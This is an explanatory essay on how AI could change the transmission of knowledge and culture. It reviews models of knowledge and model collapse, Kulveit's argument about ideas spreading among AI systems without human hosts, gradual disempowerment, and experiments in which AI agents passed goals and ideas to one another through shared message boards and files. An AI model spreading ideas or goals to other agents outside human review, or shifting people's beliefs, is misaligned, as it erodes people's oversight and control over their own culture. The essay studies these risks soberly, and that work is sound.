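| 0 | 0 | 0% |

A small group of dedicated people can preserve much more knowledge than its share of the original effort would suggest. A society that lost 99 per cent of its contributions would still lose a lot of knowledge, even if it avoided a complete collapse. The protection such a group provides could also be temporary, because if AI takes over the work on which beginners practise, fewer people may become experts later.

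### When AI gets worse with use

Less human effort could also harm AI systems through model collapse, a loss of accuracy and variety that can occur when developers train AI models on the output of earlier models. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) includes this effect in a game where pairs of people share the benefits of their work equally. Each person can do their part, have AI do it or do nothing.

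In one example, a person's work costs them 2 and creates benefits of 4.5, half of which go to their partner. AI work costs 1.5 and is as good as human work when few people use it, but its benefits fall to 4.5 − 2x when a share x of people do. People switch to AI until both options give them the same payoff, which happens when half of them use it. Each AI user then saves 0.5 in costs but creates 1 less in benefits, and their partner bears half of that loss. The average payoff is then 2.25, down from 2.5 when nobody used AI.

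Baumann and colleagues prove that AI always lowers welfare if people would have done the work without it and end up using a mixture of AI and their own effort. For work that nobody would otherwise do, AI raises welfare if it is worth using at all. The harm occurs only if AI gets much worse as its use grows. AI systems have so far improved while their use has grown, which means other advances have more than offset any such damage.

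### Combining people and algorithms

In *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, Czaplicka, Baumann and Rahwan (2024) found that knowledge can accumulate faster when people learn both from one another and from an algorithm. They simulated 100 people who acquire techniques one at a time, each building on the last. Everyone has a budget of 1,000 units. An attempt to invent the next technique uses 10 units, copying one from the most successful neighbour uses 5 and getting one from the algorithm uses 1. The algorithm has access to every technique anyone has invented and recommends the most valuable one the person is ready to learn. People try to invent something only when they find nothing to copy.

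Techniques became more complex as people used the algorithm more, but they were most valuable when people learned from both the algorithm and their neighbours. The best result came from a very sparse network, with one neighbour per person on average, in which people used the algorithm about 70 per cent of the time. People with more neighbours did best when they used the algorithm less. When everyone relied on the algorithm alone, they invented fewer techniques, so it had fewer good ones to recommend.

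This more hopeful result comes from a different assumption about what people do with the effort they save. In the simulation by Czaplicka and colleagues, when copying takes little effort, people have more left for invention. In the model of knowledge collapse, people who get good advice do less. The dispute over Stack Overflow is about the same question.

### Why partly separated groups can invent more

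In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) tested whether close contact can limit invention. They asked 144 students in groups of six to develop a remedy for a virtual virus by combining ingredients three at a time. Successful combinations unlocked new ingredients along two separate paths, and the best remedies required advanced ingredients from both.

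In 12 groups, everyone saw the results of all five other members after each of 72 attempts. The other 12 groups were each split into three pairs, and for the first 36 attempts people saw only their partner's results. After that, individual members occasionally visited another pair. None of the fully connected groups completed both paths, but seven of the 12 partly connected groups did and then combined them.

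The fully connected groups scored higher at first. Their members quickly copied one another's successes, so the whole group followed one path, and starting again on the other would have lowered their scores. In the partly connected groups, the separated pairs often took different paths and could combine their discoveries once they met. Five of these groups still failed, and in three of those, all three pairs had happened to choose the same path.

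An AI system that gives everyone the best known solution could have the same effect as full connection, even among people who never meet. It could act more like the visitors if groups developed their own ideas first and then used AI to learn about other groups' work. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* cites other models where an intermediate level of connection works best. It also gives the example of the BaYaka, hunter-gatherers in Central Africa. One study found that they used 32 medicinal plants, although no one person knew them all.

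The best degree of separation between groups depends on how hard a skill is to copy. Participants in the experiment could reproduce a discovery perfectly, so small groups lost nothing. In Henrich's formula, dividing 1,000 learners into ten isolated groups of 100 turns a gain of 0.48 per generation in the harder skill into a loss of 1.82. If AI teaching reduced the copying loss by more than 26 per cent without reducing the spread, these groups would keep improving. AI could therefore make separate traditions easier to sustain if their members used it to learn their own group's skills.

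### When AI adds knowledge

The models above mostly assume that AI passes on or recombines what people already know, which is no longer a safe assumption in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open problem about how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

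Recombination can also produce something new. Derex and Boyd give the example of the bench vice, which combines a screw with a lever. A system that only recombined existing ideas could still make discoveries if it found combinations that people had missed and tested whether they worked.

Acemoglu and colleagues extend their model to include AI that adds knowledge. They have in mind fields where computers can check results, such as games, algorithms and formal proofs. In this extension, AI adds a fixed amount to general knowledge each period, which has the same mathematical effect as the dedicated people in the last table. If AI added 1 unit per period, people would have a 90 per cent chance of a useful estimate even if they contributed nothing.

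In this extension, general knowledge can no longer fall to zero. AI discoveries also encourage human effort, because more general knowledge makes studying a particular case more worthwhile. If the rate of AI discovery stays the same, more accurate advice still discourages effort and lowers knowledge. If discovery and advice both improve, knowledge can rise or fall depending on which improves faster. Knowledge is more likely to rise in mathematics than in fields where testing an idea takes years or requires observations that only people can make.

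The conclusions of the other models change as well. If AI work in the game by Baumann and colleagues were worth 6.5 at first and 4.5 once everybody used it, everyone would use AI and the average payoff would rise from 2.5 to 3.

In Henrich's model, AI could become the performer everyone copies. For the harder skill, learners would be 6.4 points behind it on average, but the best of 1,000 would typically surpass it by about half a point. If the AI system improved by more than that each generation, it would stay ahead, and people's average skill would eventually rise as fast as the AI system's. Variety among people would then no longer limit growth, though it would matter again if the AI system stopped improving. This works only if people can learn what the AI system does.

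### Whether people need to understand

People can improve a technique by learning from one another, even without knowing why it works, as Maxime Derex and colleagues argued in a 2019 paper cited by Zhong and colleagues. In Henrich's model, learners copy the best performer, and lucky copying errors produce much of the progress.

Learners need enough information to reproduce a technique. In an experiment from *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, some players could see which resources went into an item, while others had to infer part of the combination. The first group could easily copy the item, and the information available to learners strongly affected how much knowledge accumulated. A computer-checked proof is easy to preserve because it records every step, and mathematicians can rely on the theorem even before they have a good explanation of why it is true.

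Understanding helps people find the next idea. *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution* (2025) compares simulated populations with and without semantic knowledge (knowledge of how things relate to one another). Populations that combined this knowledge with learning from others accumulated innovations faster. A proof that people can use but not explain may therefore do little to help them solve a different problem.

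The growth of mathematics may not depend on whether a person or an AI system has this understanding. If AI systems can build on their own proofs, the number of known theorems can keep rising while people understand a smaller share of them. Human understanding can still matter for human decisions, because people need some general knowledge to judge whether advice fits their situation. AI systems that could make this judgement themselves would weaken a central assumption of the knowledge-collapse model. Decisions could then remain good while people's knowledge declined, although people would be worse prepared if the systems failed.

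People can also learn what AI discovers and pass it on. In an experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues, people kept passing on a machine's strategy for a simple game after the machines were no longer involved. A long proof is harder to pass on, so mathematicians add to human knowledge when they extract a method from it that others can learn and apply elsewhere, even if a computer has already checked the theorem.

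## What could change if culture spreads without people

People can keep passing on a discovery after the AI system that made it is gone. AI systems may also become able to keep an idea in circulation after people stop passing it on. In his 2026 essay *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, Jan Kulveit, who studies AI risk at Charles University in Prague, argues that this would remove a limit on how much an idea can harm people and still survive.

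### An idea that destroyed its hosts

In 1856 Nongqawuse, a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa, had a vision that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would rise, bring better cattle and drive out the British colonists. A cattle disease was spreading at the time, which made the prophecy easier to believe. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and a year later about 40,000 people had starved. Nobody seems to hold the belief today, and in Kulveit's account it died out with the community it destroyed.

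Ideas have so far needed living people to remember and repeat them, and Kulveit argues that this restricts which ideas can last. For example, a cake recipe would not last if it were millions of words long or killed the cook. Ideologies can still do great harm, but those that last tend to harm outsiders.

The Xhosa case does not isolate this mechanism, because the prophecy also visibly failed. The Xhosa are now one of South Africa's largest peoples, as a reader of the essay pointed out, so survivors may have learned from that failure. But learning from failure also protects people only if the idea needs people to spread it.

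### A second host

Kulveit compares harmful ideas to pathogens. A pathogen that kills its host too quickly has little time to reach the next one, so natural selection tends to limit how deadly it becomes. This limit does not protect a second species that the pathogen infects only occasionally. Rabies, for example, kills almost everyone who develops symptoms and hardly ever passes between people, but it persists because dogs and other animals spread it. If ideas came to spread mainly between AI systems, people would be the occasional host. *Cognition spaces* (2026) similarly argues that for most of history ideas could persist only in human minds and institutions, whereas AI systems can now copy them quickly and easily.

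An illustration with invented numbers makes the argument more precise. Suppose a cultural variant competes with a rival. People carry a share h of all transmission, and AI systems carry the rest. Compared with its rival, the variant spreads 50 per cent less well through people, perhaps because it harms them, and 10 per cent better through AI systems. For every copy of the rival, there are then

0.5h + 1.1(1 − h) = 1.1 − 0.6h

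copies of the variant. This number is above 1 when h is below one sixth. If people carry half of all transmission, the number is 0.8 and the variant dies out. If they carry a tenth, it is 1.04, and the variant doubles relative to its rival about every 18 rounds.

In general, the variant gains when h is below b/(s + b), where s is its loss through people and b is its advantage through AI systems. The table gives this threshold for several values of s and b.

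| Loss through people | AI advantage of 1% | AI advantage of 10% | AI advantage of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 50% | 83% |
| 50% | 2% | 17% | 50% |
| 100% | 1% | 9% | 33% |

A variant that has an advantage in spreading through AI can become more common even if people never pass it on, provided that people account for a small enough share of transmission. Without that advantage, a variant that spreads less well through people never becomes more common, however small their share.

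The formula assumes that people and AI systems learn from the same pool. If each learned mostly from its own kind, a variant could persist among AI systems at any value of h and keep spreading to people. Suppose people's preference for a variant is −0.5, and an AI system that keeps promoting it converts 2 per cent of the people not already using it in each generation. Under the earlier formula for such promotion, about 4 per cent of people would use the variant for as long as the promotion lasted.

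The old limit on harmful culture was never strict, because a practice can last as long as people pass it on, even if it harms them. Another reader of the essay mentions the poisonous elixirs of immortality that people in China used for centuries. When the harm appears late, a practice can spread before anyone connects it to the harm.

### Culture in gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of the economy, the state and culture without any AI system trying to seize power. All three serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without people. If AI replaced people in most roles, both reasons would weaken.

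According to the paper, AI systems that write, recommend and summarise would favour cultural variants that are easy for AI systems to understand and reproduce. They would also create and test variants much faster than people can, leaving societies less time to develop defences against harmful ones.

The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and these texts became training data. Models from other companies later took on the same character after a few lines of prompting. But human approval evidently still mattered a good deal. People did much of the spreading because they found Sydney fascinating, and companies now usually adjust their public models to keep the character from appearing.

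Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, human culture flourishes but loses influence. They compare this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, which now produce more elaborate art and have wider connections than before but remain marginal within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, culture operates mainly between AI systems, and people neither understand it nor benefit from it.

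### Memetic capture and the proposed remedies

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) develops the cultural part of this theory. Memetic capture occurs when AI agents gradually displace people from producing, selecting, passing on and contesting culture, until culture no longer mainly serves people and they can no longer recognise the change. This can happen through the works people consume, the algorithms that choose those works, and the AI companions and advisers that replace human conversation partners. Sahoo considers displacement from culture more dangerous than displacement from the economy because people notice losing a job but may not notice their values changing.

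The two papers propose overlapping remedies.

| Aim | *Gradual Disempowerment* | *Memetic Capture* |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the problem | Track who creates popular content, how close people are to AI companions and how well AI can create ideologies | Combine human shares of production, selection and social contact with the diversity of AI output in one index |
| Limit AI influence | Require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership and tax AI revenue | Approve new kinds of cultural AI before release and set minimum levels of diversity |
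| Strengthen people | Speed up democratic processes and develop AI delegates that represent people's interests | Give binding powers to randomly selected citizens' assemblies |
| Coordinate between countries | Seek international agreement | Create a body with votes weighted by cultural diversity |

Sahoo's index is a weighted average of four scores between 0 and 1. Someone who spends three hours a day with people and one with AI companions scores 0.75 for social contact. The index is a rough measure of h, people's share of transmission in the two-host illustration. It doesn't estimate s or b, so it could fall sharply while culture remained good for people, or stay high while people spread something harmful among themselves.

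The papers also disagree about who should hold power over culture. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state with more control over cultural expression could escape democratic accountability, and they regard limits on AI mainly as stopgaps. Sahoo would give citizens' assemblies authority that regulators could not override, but acknowledges that organised interests might capture the assemblies. If an assembly chose more AI culture even as the index fell, Sahoo would respect that choice while keeping the means to reverse it, and admits that the tension cannot be fully resolved.

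### A simulated contest for beliefs

In *The Digital Ecosystem of Beliefs*, Bossens, Feng and Ong (2024) simulated people and AI systems competing for attention on a video platform. The simulation, called Digico, had 10 AI agents and 20 human agents. Each agent held a belief, represented by a number between 0 and 9. Agents posted messages and read four at a time, and reading them could change an agent's belief. Every 50 steps, an evolutionary algorithm adjusted the agents' posting strategies to favour those that had attracted more views. The simulation penalised agents for posting messages that differed from their beliefs.

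With no special advantages, the AI agents got about a third of the views, in line with their numbers. When the researchers kept the agents' beliefs fixed and let them post more often, evolve faster and count for more in recommendations, their share rose to 84 per cent. Posting rate and influence on recommendations mattered most. When influence had the greatest weight in the recommendation algorithm, the AI agents got 95 per cent of the views.

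A different advantage, never changing their own belief, mattered most for what the AI agents could make human agents believe. Only 5 per cent of the human agents held the extreme belief 0 when the AI agents had no advantages. That share rose to 48 per cent when the AI agents always believed 0, and to 49 per cent when they had all the other advantages too. Agents with a fixed belief are called committed agents, and they can shift a population's beliefs in much simpler models too.

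The human agents were most vulnerable when they relied on a few fixed sources. Of these agents, 72 per cent adopted belief 0, rising to as much as 85 per cent when the researchers cut them off from most channels. When agents instead learned to trust the sources that did well, a stronger penalty for posting against their own beliefs reduced the share adopting belief 0 from 38 to 30 per cent. In a larger run with 100 AI agents and 200 human ones, the AI agents again dominated the views, but beliefs were spread much more evenly because every agent had more sources to learn from.

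Bossens and colleagues say that their agents may not behave like real users. The simulation also doesn't test Kulveit's argument, because belief 0 did the human agents no harm. To test it, researchers would have to make a belief harmful to the people who hold it and then check whether AI agents can make it persist.

### Indifference is not hostility

If ideas no longer need people to spread, selection stops favoring ideas that help people, but it doesn't start favoring ideas that hurt them, just as a person's death doesn't help the rabies virus spread. One reader of Kulveit's essay objects that by his reasoning the Xhosa should be doomed, since most of the world's ideas have never needed Xhosa minds to spread. Another reader expects the most successful ideas among AI agents to be whatever those agents tend to repeat, which could be very strange without affecting people.

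Kulveit does not expect ideas like the Xhosa prophecy to be the main danger. He thinks it more plausible that successful variants will persuade people to spend their resources on spreading them through AI. Selection would then favour variants that take resources from people, although the harm would still be a by-product. Indifference could also be dangerous if AI systems and people competed for land and energy, as Kulveit and colleagues fear in their discussion of the economy. The objection weakens the case that culture will actively target people, but neglect remains a risk wherever people have something that helps a variant spread.

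### People still choose and pay for AI

Companies train AI systems to please customers, and people stop using systems they dislike. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes this as a second evolutionary process, in which human preferences shape how machines behave. Tom Davidson, who researches the effects of advanced AI, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people can dominate the demand for culture even if AI supplies most of it. AI systems whose shared culture harmed people would lose customers. People who fell for exploitative content would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing.

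Kulveit replied to Davidson that economists usually take consumers' preferences as given, but culture largely forms them. If AI systems produced most culture, they would influence what consumers want. He pointed out that people abroad with very little money can already influence political debate in the United States through anonymous accounts. Davidson answered that people would still own the AI systems that produce culture. Another participant doubted that this would help, since owners who compete for attention already fill the internet with clickbait.

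The eight-week experiment on hidden persuasion partly supports Davidson, because an assistant that argued against its users' views hardly changed those views. But the experiment altered only one source of information and left the rest of the participants' culture as it was.

People also give up some of their role in selection when they let AI systems choose for them. In a study that Kulveit (2025) announced, language models chose between products, academic papers and films using short descriptions, and consistently favoured items that a language model had described over those that a person had described. An AI shopping assistant with this bias would reward sellers for writing descriptions that AI systems favour, even if its owner did not care about the wording.

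Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, work out when AI systems' dependence on people keeps the systems useful to people. In their model, AI systems of the same type can all fail at once because they share parameters and equipment. Helping people slows a type's growth in normal times. But if people prefer to repair the systems that helped them, helpfulness acts as insurance against these failures, and selection can favour it.

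AI systems' dependence on people for repairs is not enough to keep the human population growing, because people also have to direct those repairs accurately. In one example, AI systems cannot repair themselves and people direct repairs with 80 per cent accuracy. Selection then keeps 20 per cent of AI activity helpful, but once AI systems are very numerous, the human population needs 32 per cent to keep growing. By the paper's formula, an accuracy above about 86 per cent would be enough. Even at 80 per cent, the AI systems cannot drive people to extinction, because the AI population collapses when too few people remain to repair it.

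This protection can disappear once AI systems can repair themselves. In a second example with partial self-repair and 98 per cent accuracy, people came out ahead in only 52 per cent of 1,000 simulated runs that differed only in when failures happened. Careful checking also takes effort but benefits everyone, so people may leave it to others. The model is about AI systems, not ideas, but the same distinction applies to culture. Human approval restrains a harmful variant only if people can tell which systems spread it and withdraw their support from those systems specifically.

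### Voters and owners can refuse

A participant in the discussion of Kulveit's essay describes living in a democracy with police, property rights and elections. The participant argues that even if their work became worthless, the police would arrest anyone who tried to seize their savings, and a government that paid destitute people nothing would lose the next election. Davidson adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, and that people could ask truthful AI advisers for help. He also thinks handing decisions to AI systems could be good for people if those systems really served their interests.

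Kulveit replies that power does not protect people whose goals have changed. He argues that the Xhosa would have voted to kill their cattle. He also rejects the idea that only a superhumanly persuasive AI could change people's goals like this. The philosopher William MacAskill helped to build a movement that convinced many people to give away money and change careers, and Kulveit expects advanced AI systems to be at least as good as MacAskill at developing new ideas. Some critics accept that many people may waste their resources in this way but see it as a familiar problem that differs only in degree. One of them estimated a chance of about 10 per cent that the problem would be existentially bad, provided people have advanced AI advisers that do what they ask.

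The two sides also disagree about what counts as harm. If people freely adopt a value that their grandparents would have hated, that may be manipulation, moral progress or neither. Votes and purchases cannot show which it is, because both reflect the changed preferences.

### The shortage of concrete cases

When a reader of the essay asked for concrete examples, Kulveit listed three scenarios: people come to see AI systems as humanity's rightful successors and give them resources, people retreat into artificial pleasure, and a culture restricts human freedom in the name of preventing harm. His only AI example in the essay itself is a comic one from 2024, when Google's AI suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, an idea from an old Reddit joke. A journalist tried it and wrote about it, and AI systems soon cited the article when they recommended an eighth of a cup of glue.

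Another reader asked why social media had not caused an existential catastrophe, since its platforms already spread ideas regardless of their effect on users. Sahoo treats social media as a precedent for serious harm. But users still write and share most of what spreads there, so it is a weak test of what could happen if culture spread without people.

Ideas spread between AI systems, as the copying on Moltbook and on a public wiki showed. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) argues that in another incident that year, AI agents in separate tests used a shared message board to pass on goals as well as information. These cases show that AI systems can act as hosts for ideas, but not that the ideas they favour are bad for people.

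### What would count as evidence

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ideas designed to spread could pass from one AI agent to another. In one setting, six agents shared a programming project. In another, agents met in pairs and forgot the conversation afterwards, so an idea survived only if an agent had saved it in a file. The researchers used a simple evolutionary process to find versions that spread well.

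Harmful ideas generally spread less well than benign ones, and several leading models completely resisted an ideology of AI supremacy. A short warning in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all spread. These results are evidence against the argument in its present form. Developers train models to reject ideas that people consider harmful, so human disapproval also limits the spread of those ideas through AI, the second host. In the two-host illustration, such ideas would have no advantage through AI, and b would be negative.

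But when an idea passed through as many as ten agents, its content often changed while it kept spreading just as well. A message about the rights of AI systems, for example, lost its position on rights and kept only the practice of treating the next agent as real. The agents passed on what they were willing to repeat, as Kulveit's argument predicts, although here the result was milder than the original. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

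Kulveit's argument would have stronger evidence if a variant persisted among AI agents for several generations of models while people rejected it, especially if the agents also kept reintroducing it to people who had given it up. So far, the history of "delve" counts against the argument, since speakers began to avoid the word and newer models no longer overuse it. If unpopular variants regularly disappear from AI systems after retraining, people still control which variants survive.

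Researchers could test this control directly by letting many groups of AI agents exchange ideas for a long time while people remove the ideas they dislike from half of the groups. If harmful ideas were no more common in the groups without human selection than in the others, the loss of human hosts would matter less than Kulveit fears. If they were more common, the difference would measure how much protection human selection provides.

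Researchers need a different test when people's approval is itself changing, because people who have adopted a variant will no longer reject it. They could ask people in advance which changes in their own values they would regard as a loss, then randomly give some of them more contact with AI-made culture. If those people's values shifted in the ways they had wanted to avoid, and they later approved of the changes, their approval would be poor evidence that culture still benefited them.
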